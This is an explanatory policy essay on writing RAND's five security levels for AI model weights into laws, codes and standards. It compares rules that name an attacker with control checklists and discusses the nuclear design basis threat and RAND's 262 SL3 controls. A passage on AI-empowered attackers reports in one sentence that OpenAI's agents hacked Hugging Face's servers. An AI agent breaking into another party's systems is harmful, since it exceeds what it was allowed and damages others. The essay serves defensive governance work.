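# Writing Security Levels for AI Model Weights into Law and Industry Standards

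## What weight security levels are and what it means to codify one

A weight security level is a grade for how well a company protects an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, from theft. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a system could withstand. A system at level 1 would probably stop an amateur, and one at level 5 might stop the best-equipped intelligence services in the world. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, proposed the five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as a shared vocabulary for AI companies and policymakers. Since then, lawmakers, standards bodies and frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability) have begun to write weight security into laws, codes and standards. Codifying a level turns it from a description of a system into something that others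 can hold a company to.

### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. EU texts call them "model parameters". Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, explain in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* that they are a series of tens of millions to trillions of numbers, which represent everything the model has learned from its data. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes.

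Training a model, which produces its weights, costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. An estimate from the same period put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, four of which make about three words), or under $5 for 750,000 words. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might infer it from them.

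The developer also cannot supervise the copy. A company that offers a model only through its own online service can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, but it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machines. Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, show roughly what happens without these controls. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that once the user has the weights, the provider's safeguards are "effectively meaningless". Security levels concern only models that a developer means to keep closed, since guarding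 one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it.

The owner of a model may never learn that its weights were stolen because, as SecurityWeek notes, an advanced intruder can copy them without altering the file. RAND adds that most advanced persistent threats (skilled groups that settle into a network and stay there) go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The size of the file does help the defender, since terabytes are hard to move out unnoticed. Even so, the absence of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, and a regulator who waits for a confirmed theft before judging a company may act too late. A leak is also permanent. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked, and points to a Meta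 model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### Five attackers, five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies and the rest mainly from government, the security industry and independent AI work. With the interviewees' help, the researchers sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, based on people, time, money, infrastructure and prior access to the target. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. The vectors range from unpatched software and exposed passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins.

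RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* then scored every pairing of attack technique and attacker from 1 to 5. A 1 means that a single operation using the technique has at most a 20 percent chance of success, and a 5 means the chance is more than 80 percent. Social engineering (tricking employees) scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for everyone from cybercrime syndicates upwards. Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, score 1 for everyone below state level and only 3 for the most capable states. The researchers first assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the technique the measure blocks, then adjusted some of these placements after further rounds of expert comment.

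| Level | Attacker it answers to | Kind of protection it implies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. | Ordinary commercial security, such as multifactor login, access logs and a cloud provider's guarded data centre. |
| SL2 | OC2: one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000, usually after easy targets. | Industry best practice without gaps, with weights on servers only and mandatory outside reviews. Insiders are not part of the threat at this level. |
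| SL3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with access. | Few people with access, narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme and two independent layers of defence. |
| SL4 | OC4: a hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the resources of a state. | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights even while in use, and four independent layers. |
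| SL5 | OC5: a thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and infrastructure that a state has built over decades. | A completely isolated network outside production use, very few trusted suppliers, safeguards equivalent to those for Top Secret material, and eight independent layers. |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The steps between levels are uneven because the attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a rule that stopped at SL3 would leave out fairly routine state espionage.

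The definitions also fall short of guarantees. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers specified for its level, though at SL2 and SL4 this covers only most of their operations. The claim for SL5 is weaker still, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations.

Each security level has two parts. The definition specifies the attacker, and the benchmark lists the measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum for stopping that attacker. "The developer shall meet SL3" could refer to either part, and a company might implement every listed measure and still fail to stop the attacker, or stop the attacker by other means. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to research know-how, renaming the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 and adding ISL1 to ISL5 for the know-how.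 A company can be at WSL4 and ISL2 at the same time, so a contract that requires only "SL4" should specify what must be protected.

### How firm the benchmarks are

The RAND researchers who devised the security levels wrote that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard". They described their benchmarks as "preliminary" and "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and said that the benchmarks should inform a security team's decisions but not supersede them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the disclaimer for their own lists two years later.

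RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only over details at SL3. They disagreed in principle about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others called unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Expert support is therefore weakest at the levels that a legislator worried about foreign states would want to codify.

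The report also has small inconsistencies. Its text puts the number of techniques open only to state-level attackers at eight, its introductory figure puts it at about a dozen, and a count of the published scores gives nine. These differences matter little in a research report whose scores are rough averages of opinion, but in a regulation, lawyers could use them to dispute what it requires.

RAND (2024) judged that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. By August 2026, SL5 looked somewhat more feasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built facility for running models that operators could build now from proven technology, provided they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those conditions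 suit national security work and pilot projects better than a mass-market chatbot, so it is still impractical to require SL5 for every product.

RAND's reason for fixing levels is also an argument for common rules. General frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST, have drifted towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. That works when a company mostly risks its own money. It works less well when a theft could harm everyone else, because two companies can sincerely hold very different ideas of "robust". RAND concedes the opposite danger, that a prescriptive list draws attention away from a particular company's actual weaknesses. Its scale relates security measures to likely results, but RAND leaves open which models need which level, if any, so someone else has to decide what result to require.

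### From a scale to a requirement

Whoever codifies a security level needs the authority to impose it. A legislature, a regulator acting under a statute, or a customer writing a contract has that authority, but a think tank publishing a research scale does not. The authority must also cover revising the level, since RAND expected its benchmarks to need correction and warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change quickly.

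The wording then has to be testable. Some of RAND's measures are nearly testable: an assessor (an independent party that checks compliance) can find out whether weights are stored only on servers and whether the company holds the encryption keys in a key management system. Other measures in the same lists are too vague to assess, such as "security-minded hardware sourcing" or a security team with generally greater capacity than at the level below. The attacker definitions are also impractical to test directly, because doing so could mean hiring a thousand specialists for several years to attempt a break-in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is one early attempt at a more exact list. The scope must be equally precise. RAND considered five settings, from training and research to internal use, public online service and copies that run on a customer's premises,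 and a requirement that omits one of them leaves weights vulnerable there.

Codifying a level also requires someone to check whether developers meet it. At present, outsiders mostly guess. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and adds that no one states this publicly. Assessors would need access to replace such guesses, and how they could get it is a large, separate subject. RAND has separately studied how government and developers could strengthen the industry's practices.

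Finally, there must be a consequence for failing to meet the required level. Because a theft can stay hidden for years, a penalty that applies only after a proven theft would seldom apply. It makes more sense to attach the consequence to the missing safeguard.

A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), uses the terms rulebook, referee and accountability for much the same elements. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies. The proposal is modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Both tie required safeguards to a hazard grade, whereas RAND's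 scale grades defences and does not specify which AI models are dangerous enough to need them.

### Five degrees of force

Rules about weight security differ in how binding they are, even when they use the same words. For example, a developer might say it will protect its next model to SL3.

If nothing enforces the statement, it is a voluntary pledge. The company can withdraw it, and breaking it damages the company's reputation and perhaps loses it some customers. The documents that developers use to match safeguards to a model's capabilities began as voluntary pledges. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December.

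A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report its security practices but sets no minimum level of security. A developer that truthfully reports SL1 has complied. The public gains information, and the authorities can punish the developer if its statement turns out to be false.

The law can go further and require a company to follow its own published policy. A developer that promised SL3 and delivered only SL2 would then be breaking the law. But the developer still chooses its own level, and unless the law restricts amendments, it can later choose a lower one. Such a law also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break than exact ones.

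With a recognised means of compliance, the law sets a general duty, such as keeping "adequate" security, and an authority accepts a particular code or standard as one way to meet it. If that standard specifies SL3, a developer at SL3 doesn't have to argue separately that its security is adequate. A developer may take another route, but must persuade the regulator that the result is as good. Although the standard is formally optional, I expect many companies to treat it as the rule to avoid having to make that case.

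With a binding minimum, the law, or a regulator acting under it, sets the lowest security level a company may use. If that level is SL3, anything less is a violation, regardless of what the company has published.

How binding a requirement is and how high a security level it sets are separate questions. Meeting a binding minimum of SL1 would take less engineering work than keeping a sincere pledge to reach SL4. Headlines about new laws often leave out both the level and how binding it is. Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that an Illinois act, in effect from 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against theft of, tampering with and unauthorised access to model weights. The act sets a binding minimum if it specifies how strong the safeguards must be. If it leaves that to each developer, the duty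 is much closer to following one's own policy.

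## Choosing between naming an attacker and listing controls

A drafter can set the required strength of safeguards against theft in two ways. An attacker-capability target names the attacker that the defence must withstand and lets the developer decide how to meet it. A control checklist names the safeguards, or controls, that the developer must use. RAND's security levels contain both, so a rule that only cites a level leaves the choice to whoever has to interpret it.

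### The same clause in two forms

A legislature that wants to protect weights against criminals and disloyal staff could write its clause as a target or as a checklist. An invented example of a target is "The developer shall withstand attempts by organised criminal groups and insiders to copy its model weights." An invented checklist for the same purpose is "The developer shall encrypt stored weights, require multi-factor login for every account that can reach them, and register every copy."

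Suppose someone discovers a flaw in the software that runs the model, and it lets any paying customer read the server's memory. In most systems, the weights are unencrypted in that memory while the model is running. Multi-factor login makes no difference because the attacker never uses a staff account. Under the checklist clause, the developer still complies after the discovery and has no duty to fix the flaw until the legislature adds to the list, unless a court reads "every copy" to include the thief's copy. Under the target clause, the developer must deal with the flaw as soon as a criminal group could exploit it. Whether a criminal group could do so is open to dispute, and the clause doesn't cover the flaw if exploiting it takes the skills of a national intelligence service.

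A checklist is easier to audit. An assessor can inspect the storage settings, sample the accounts and compare the register with a scan of the company's disks, and a second assessor would probably reach the same result. Both might still pass a developer that keeps its decryption keys next to the encrypted files, since the clause doesn't mention keys. To audit the target clause, an assessor has to predict how an attack would go. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a workshop of US officials and researchers who saw this as a central difficulty. Inspectors can measure the emissions from a smokestack continuously, but they can only predict how a plant will perform in a rare catastrophe. Theft of frontier weights is more like the catastrophe. An assessor can hire a team to attempt a break-in, but if that team fails, another attacker might still succeed.

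Finally, suppose the weights turn up for sale and the regulator sues. Under the checklist clause, the court looks at whether the encryption, logins and register were in place. The company wins if they were, however poor the rest of its security, but loses if a researcher had kept one unregistered test copy, even if the thief never touched it. Under the target clause, the regulator has to show what kind of attacker the thief was. The traces may be gone by then, and the company has a motive to blame a foreign state, because the clause doesn't cover states. The word "withstand" is also ambiguous. If it means that criminals never succeed, every theft by criminals is a violation. If it means that they would probably fail, one theft doesn't prove a violation, because even a defence that stops nine attempts in ten lets one through.

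A drafter can fix some of this by writing "would probably fail" into the target and by basing violations on the state of the defences rather than on whether a theft has occurred. Even with both changes, someone still has to predict whether an attack would succeed.

### Where the two clauses sit among other rules

Scholars of regulation call a rule that sets a result "performance-based" and a rule that sets the means "prescriptive". In a presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese also distinguishes micro rules, which address one contributor to a problem, from macro rules, which address the problem itself. A requirement to encrypt stored weights is prescriptive and micro, while a requirement to withstand organised criminal groups is performance-based and close to macro.

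A drafter can also require a result for a single theft pathway, which neither invented clause does. For example, a rule might say that no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave the servers that hold the weights. An assessor can measure this, the developer can choose how to achieve it, and a thief would need 100 days to remove a one-terabyte file. The limit covers only theft over the network, so somebody could still carry out a disk.

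Coglianese's scheme also includes macro rules about means. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* describes rules that direct a company to carry out a planning process aimed at a public goal. A duty to write and follow a security policy is a rule of this kind, since it specifies neither the attacker nor the controls.

The line between naming an attacker and listing controls is blurry. In *Wood v. General Motors*, a 1988 opinion quoted in Mercatus Center research, an American court observed that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. Similarly, at the top of RAND's scale, if only an isolated facility could stop an OC5 operation, a rule that names OC5 would in practice require such a facility. The US Office of Management and Budget, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, calls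 it "misleading and inappropriate" to describe a rule as a performance standard when there is only one feasible way to meet it.

There is little evidence about which kind of rule works better. Coglianese and Nash searched the literature, asked colleagues and found no systematic study comparing performance standards with the alternatives. Fourteen years later, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* still described the reasons for using performance standards as "largely theoretical and conjectural". In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and payment cards, but could not tell from public data which approach produced the strongest security. A drafter therefore has to rely on arguments and individual cases.

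### The case for a target

The best argument for naming an attacker is that nobody has a settled list of controls for SL4 and SL5. A legislature that fixed a list now would write one side of the disagreement among RAND's experts into law. If the law instead names the attacker a developer must withstand, the developer can adopt better protection as soon as it exists, and must respond to new attacks even before the law is amended.

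Flexibility also saves money and avoids useless work. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that houses dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would enclose much of an open campus, while controls on the building's doors would protect the chemicals better. Frontier developers' circumstances also differ, since some own their data centres and others rent them.

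Some workshop participants also called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf", because a detailed list of controls can hide the fact that nobody knows how much safety it provides. Setting a target instead requires the regulator to state openly which attackers the public will be protected from and, by omission, which it won't.

The main weakness of naming an attacker is that the developer usually judges its own success. One workshop participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which companies interpret their models and data so that their own plans look adequate. Self-assessment has a discouraging record even where the requirements are concrete. The US Department of Defense let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. According to Mitch and colleagues, audits in 2019 found that some contractors lacked multi-factor authentication. If companies get that wrong,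 their estimates of how they would fare against a professional criminal group deserve even less trust.

Companies may also prepare for the test rather than the threat. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* compares Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests to "teaching to the test" in schools. In a similar scandal, the Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy diesel engines in 1998 and settled for $83 million, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. An AI developer could likewise strengthen the systems that a hired attack team will see and neglect the rest.

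Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, a grade in the company's own safety policy, names the attackers it covers. The version quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use untargeted techniques. It aimed for weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", which is vague enough to make optimism easier. The reviewers gave Anthropic 10 percent on the relevant criterion because the standard set no quantitative threshold. The criticism is fair, but a number would help less than it seems to, because an assessor has no reliable way to measure a precise threshold such as "less than a 10 percent chance of theft a year".

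### The nuclear design basis threat

Nuclear power has the best-established rule that names an attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the adversaries that certain licensed sites must be able to defeat, and calls each description a design basis threat. They cover sabotage that would release radiation and theft of nuclear material. The NRC says they have been part of its regulations since 1979.

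The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012) explains that the threat includes the number of attackers, their training, and the weapons and tactics they could use. The public regulation gives only general characteristics, and the details are classified. Licensees must defend against the threat "with high assurance". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007), each site uses the threat to work out its own defensive strategy and carries it out through physical security and contingency plans.

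The NRC has had to change its description of the attacker. It imposed new threat requirements by order in April 2003, proposed a general rule in November 2005 and published the final version in March 2007. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the revision covered attacks by land, water and the internet, and added attackers "willing to kill or be killed". The revision left out attacks from the air.

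A law on model weights could borrow several of these features. It could describe the attacker in general terms in public and put the details in a confidential annex, so that developers know what to prepare for and thieves don't learn the limits of the defence. It could let the regulator act quickly by order and write the general rule later. Nearly four years passed between the NRC's orders and its final rule, which would be a very long time in AI. The law could also make clear where the operator's duty ends, as the exclusion of air attacks does. If a rule on weights requires developers to defend only against criminal groups, someone else has to be responsible for defending against foreign intelligence services.

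The analogy is imperfect. A regulator can describe an assault team by its size and weapons, which limit what the team can do at the gate. In a cyberattack, one person with an unknown software flaw may achieve more than fifty people without one. The nuclear rules are also the standard example of setting a target by naming an attacker, yet they list controls too. They divide each site into zones, require barriers, restrict access, and set requirements for investigating and training guards.

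### The case for a checklist

With a checklist, a developer knows what to buy and an assessor knows what to look for. The company can estimate the cost before the law takes effect, and competitors can see that everyone has to meet the same requirements. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the prescriptive American rules for contractors with classified information were easier to understand and follow because they left little ambiguity. Some companies of every size would rather be told what to do than pay to figure it out themselves.

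Coglianese and Nash suggest that prescriptive rules, such as lists of required controls, may be preferable when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work. Mitch and colleagues found that such rules can also work well when the regulated companies have similar systems, as in the payment card industry. Multi-factor login and encrypted storage meet Coglianese and Nash's condition. The argument for a list is strongest at SL1 to SL3, where RAND's experts mostly agreed on the measures.

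However, people can complete a list of controls without thinking about security. One expert interviewed by Mitch and colleagues described companies that treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they finish. The checks can also fail. Researchers who evaluated the scanning tools used for payment card certification found that some tools missed known vulnerabilities and that companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

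Lists of controls also go out of date. Rules that set targets partly share this problem, because companies depend on the guidance that comes with them, and that guidance needs updating. The US programme for high-risk chemical sites set 18 outcome-based standards and let each site choose its measures. According to Mitch and colleagues, the government did not review or update the programme's cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some sites found it no longer relevant.

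### Why installed controls do not prove an outcome

Even if a developer installs every control on a list, an attacker might still steal the weights. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) matches its controls to 31 highly feasible attack vectors. For a rough calculation, suppose that the controls block each vector with probability *p*, that the vectors are independent, that the attacker tries all of them, and that one success is enough to steal the weights. The chance that the controls block all 31 vectors is then *p*³¹.

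| Chance that each route holds | Chance that all 31 hold |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 0.04 |
| 0.95 | about 0.20 |
| 0.99 | about 0.73 |
| 0.999 | about 0.97 |

These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. On these assumptions, a 0.95 probability of each route holding keeps the weights safe only one time in five, even though 0.95 sounds like good security. For a nine-in-ten chance overall, each route would have to hold with a probability of about 0.997. An audit that records every control as "installed" can't distinguish 0.95 from 0.997.

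The assumptions that routes fail independently and that the attacker tries every one are simplifications. Defences often share a weakness, such as one administrator's account. If each route has a 0.95 chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95 when they always hold or fail together, and zero when the failures are spread so that some route is always open. An attacker may also give up early, and the defence has about a 0.77 chance of holding against someone who tries only five independent routes. Failed attempts may also alert the defenders. Many attack vectors only bring an intruder closer to the weights, so one success often isn't enough to reach them.

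The calculation also shows the value of the two independent layers of defence that RAND expects at SL3. If each layer stops 95 percent of attempts, both fail only once in 400 attempts. Each route then holds with a probability of 0.9975, and all 31 hold with a probability of about 0.93. This gain depends on the layers being independent, which an assessor can't establish just by confirming that both exist, since the same stolen password might disable them both.

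### Combining the two

Drafters rarely use one approach alone. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* found that regulators usually combine goals with guidelines, or detailed rules with exceptions. A hybrid for model weights would set a target, list controls and let the developer substitute equivalents. The EU's code of practice has a similar combination. The invented clause might then read: "The developer shall protect its weights so that organised criminal groups and insiders would probably fail to copy them. It shall at least encrypt stored weights, require multi-factor login and register every copy. It may replace any of these controls with one that it has shown to protect equally well."

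The words "at least" make the list a floor, so a developer that has installed every listed control must still deal with the memory flaw described earlier. A drafter could instead make the list a safe harbour, so that a developer with all the listed controls counts as having met the target. Companies would prefer this because they would know when they had done enough. But a safe harbour has the same gap as a plain checklist when a new attack appears. One compromise is to end the protection for a particular attack route once the developer knows, or the regulator has told it, that the list doesn't block that route. The developer would then have to address that route but would still be protected for attacks it didn't know about.

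Other industries have already allowed substitution. The payment card standard lets companies use alternative practices if they can show that these meet the same security objectives. American chemical sites had to submit security plans for review until the programme's legal authority expired in 2023. Coglianese and Nash call such provisions equivalency clauses.

The developer should have to prove that a substitute is equivalent to the listed control. It knows its own systems, it chose to depart from the list, and it gains if the substitute is cheaper. If the regulator had to prove that the substitute was inadequate, it would have to reconstruct the developer's security from outside, and the substitute would stay in use during the dispute. Coglianese and Nash describe the underlying issue as who "owns" the uncertainty, and in this case the developer both creates the uncertainty and is best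 placed to reduce it.

However, a company must be able to meet this burden. If nobody knows how much protection a listed control gives, a developer can't show that something else gives as much. The rule should therefore state the purpose of each control. If the stated purpose of multi-factor login is to stop an attacker with a stolen password, the developer can show that its alternative also stops that attacker. The developer should also have to show that the alternative doesn't depend on the same account or supplier as another layer, because a shared dependency would worsen the result of the calculation above without anyone noticing.

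Slow approval would also cause problems. Mitch and colleagues report that delays in FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, led some agencies to use uncertified services. A deadline for the regulator would help, and the developer could keep the original control running while it waits. But if the listed control itself turns out to be dangerous, for example because attackers have found a flaw in a required product, the developer should replace it at once and supply the proof afterwards.

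### When weaker attackers gain stronger tools

A serious objection to naming an attacker is that AI changes what attackers can do. A rule written for the criminals of 2024 might be useless against criminals with the tools of 2026. Members of the team that devised RAND's levels share this concern, writing in an essay for IFP's *The Launch Sequence* that AI models will increasingly empower adversaries who have fewer resources.

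The evidence from 2026 supports them up to a point. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, cites a May report by Google about criminals who were preparing a mass-exploitation campaign with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about). Google assessed with high confidence that AI had helped to develop the exploit. Anthropic reported in June that people were increasingly using models for malware, password theft and the extraction of stolen data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make intrusions more effective and efficient.

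None of these cases is a theft of frontier weights. A mass campaign looks for easy victims, but someone stealing weights has to get past the defenses of one well-protected company. RUSI also notes that most of the documented activity used closed models, whose providers can still ban the user. Bans may become less effective because open-weight models are nearly as capable. Defenders benefit from the same tools. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked its servers.

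How much the objection matters depends on how the rule describes the attacker. A description by technique goes out of date fastest. The ASL-3 wording quoted above excluded state programmes with "novel attack chains", on the apparent assumption that only the stronger attackers would have them, and an AI-built zero-day held by criminals weakens that assumption. A description by headcount also goes out of date if software agents can do the work of several of RAND's ten professionals. A description by identity, such as "organised criminal groups", stays current longer because the developer's duty grows as criminals improve, but the duty can become much more expensive without any vote or consultation.

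Defining attackers by identity also leaves a gap, as the Hugging Face incident shows. Another company's AI agents are neither an organised criminal group nor insiders, so the invented target clause wouldn't cover them. It would be safer to require protection against anyone with the capability of an organised criminal group, "using tools available at the time". The checklist is less suited to changing tools because it stays the same while attackers improve.

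The regulator still has to revisit the target. If criminals become able to do what only states could do before, a level chosen to stop criminals may require controls that its drafters reserved for a higher level, and the developer and its assessor may disagree about whether criminals have become that capable. The regulator could publish a dated description of the named attacker's current capabilities, revise it at least once a year, and issue an urgent order when something important changes between revisions. Developers would then have a common description to build against, and a court would know which version applied on a given date.

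## Turning a security level into a control catalogue

A clause that names an attacker and sets minimum controls still needs a list of those controls. The three in the invented clause (encryption, multi-factor login and a register of copies) wouldn't stop a professional gang for long. A serious list has dozens or hundreds of entries. Drafters usually start from a control catalogue, an organised list of safeguards for systems in general, then pick and rewrite the entries that matter for their attacker. Two groups did this for weight security in 2026. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort by security engineers and strategists, published 43 controls for SL5 in March, and RAND published 262 for SL3 in August.

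### NIST's catalogue and its blanks

Both groups worked from NIST's Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53). The catalogue's fifth revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers threats including human error, natural disasters and foreign intelligence services. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) puts the total at over 1,000 controls in 20 families, such as access control and incident response. The paper also recommended that NIST or an industry body draw up a similar catalogue for frontier AI, because none existed at the time.

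Each control has a code. AC-3 is the third control in the access control family, and AC-3(2) is an enhancement, an addition that makes AC-3 stricter. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-3(2), for example, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, and the organisation chooses which ones. A developer could leave exporting the weights off its list and still comply with the letter of the control, which would let a single engineer export them. Whoever fills in the blanks therefore decides much of what a control requires, and a law that copied NIST's text with the blanks still open would leave that decision to the developer.

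Few organisations need all 1,000 controls. NIST publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests the high-impact baseline as one option for protecting unreleased weights. But because RAND's levels depend on the attacker rather than on the harm a breach would cause, meeting that baseline doesn't show that a company has reached SL3.

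An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. It keeps NIST's requirements, fills in some of the blanks they leave, and adds guidance. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 Standard as an overlay partly so that companies already using NIST's controls can see what SL5 changes. NIST has also been working on overlays for AI systems.

### From an attacker to a list

A control catalogue for SL3 has to protect the weights against OC3 attackers, meaning a team of ten professionals or an insider with access. The type of attacker determines which routes to the weights the drafter has to cover. Ten professionals can trick employees, steal passwords and look for software flaws. The drafter can leave out side-channel attacks, which RAND rated least feasible for anyone below state level.

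The drafter next writes down the feasible routes and looks in SP 800-53 for controls that would block each of them. An invented and very small version of the result might look like this:

| Feasible route | NIST control | Version for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer with access copies the weights. | AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two people must approve every export of weights. |
| A gang steals a researcher's password. | AC-6, least privilege | No personal account can read the weights directly. |
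| An intruder sends the weights out over the network. | SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | The network blocks large transfers from the servers that hold the weights. |
| A technician walks out with a disk. | SC-28, protecting stored information | The company encrypts stored weights and keeps the keys elsewhere. |

Filling in the last column takes most of the work. AC-6, for example, allows users, and software acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. In an ordinary office, this might mean an accountant can't open personnel files. It would be harder to apply at an AI company, where many researchers can plausibly say they need the weights to fine-tune the model, test it or study its internal workings.

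A version for SL3 could therefore read: "No personal account may read stored weights. Researchers shall submit jobs to a service that loads the weights, runs an approved operation and returns only the results." This illustrative wording doesn't come from RAND's catalogue, but it follows RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3. It is also much easier to check than the original, because an assessor can log in as a researcher and try to copy the file.

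Finally, the drafter maps the controls back to the routes to find gaps. One gap is the flaw described in the previous section, which lets a paying customer read the memory of the server that runs the model. Two-person approval, least privilege and disk encryption don't stop this, and a block on large transfers fails if the customer takes the weights a little at a time. The drafter could add SC-49, which requires hardware to enforce the separation between parts of a system, and specify that the hardware must separate the weights in memory from the software that handles customers' requests. But on RAND's scale, protection of weights in use starts only at SL4, so the drafter has to decide whether to require it at SL3 or openly accept the gap.

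The mapping works only if the routes are specific. A separate RAND table of AI security controls has an entry for encrypting weights and restricting access to authorised staff, which it matches to broad threats such as "Model Theft". An assessor couldn't use that label to find a gap, because it describes the loss and not how the thief got in.

It also helps to record what each control fails to stop. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, recommends SP 800-53 controls for threats to AI systems in its *SAFEAI Full Report*. The report also discusses residual risk, which is the risk left once the controls are in place. For the stolen disk in the table above, the residual risk might be that the thief also bribes the person in charge of the keys.

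### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* on 25 August 2026. Its catalogue has the same elements as the small table but is far larger. The attackers are organised cybercriminals and insiders, and the 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. That is more than eight controls per vector on average, and probably more in practice, because one control, such as least privilege, can block several vectors. This overlap gives a developer layers of defence, provided that the controls don't share a weakness.

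RAND designed the controls to be adopted gradually within six to 12 months. A developer starting with none of them would have to install about five a week to finish in a year, or ten a week to finish in six months. Most frontier developers are already further along, if the FAR.AI speaker's estimate is right. The schedule is RAND's judgement of what is feasible, and companies have had only about six weeks to try it.

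The schedule matters almost as much to a legislature as the list of controls. If developers can adopt the controls in stages, a law can set a deadline for each stage, starting with the controls against the easiest routes of attack. The estimate also weakens the objection that developers would need years to meet a binding minimum at SL3. A legislature that accepted the estimate could reasonably have the duty take effect a year after passing the law.

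RAND also now presents SL3 as "a standardized framework", although its researchers said in 2024 that the levels weren't meant as a standard. This change is easier to defend for SL3, where its experts mostly agreed, than it would be for SL4 or SL5. RAND began the project on its own initiative and paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so the catalogue's 262 controls bind nobody until a legislature, a regulator or a customer adopts them.

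The choice of attacker limits the protection the catalogue offers. A developer with all 262 controls in place could still lose its weights to a state operation. The catalogue also depends on a judgement made in 2026 about which routes are highly feasible. If better tools make another route easy for criminals, a regulator can compare that route with the existing controls and add whatever is missing, without reviewing the whole list again.

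### The SL5 Standard

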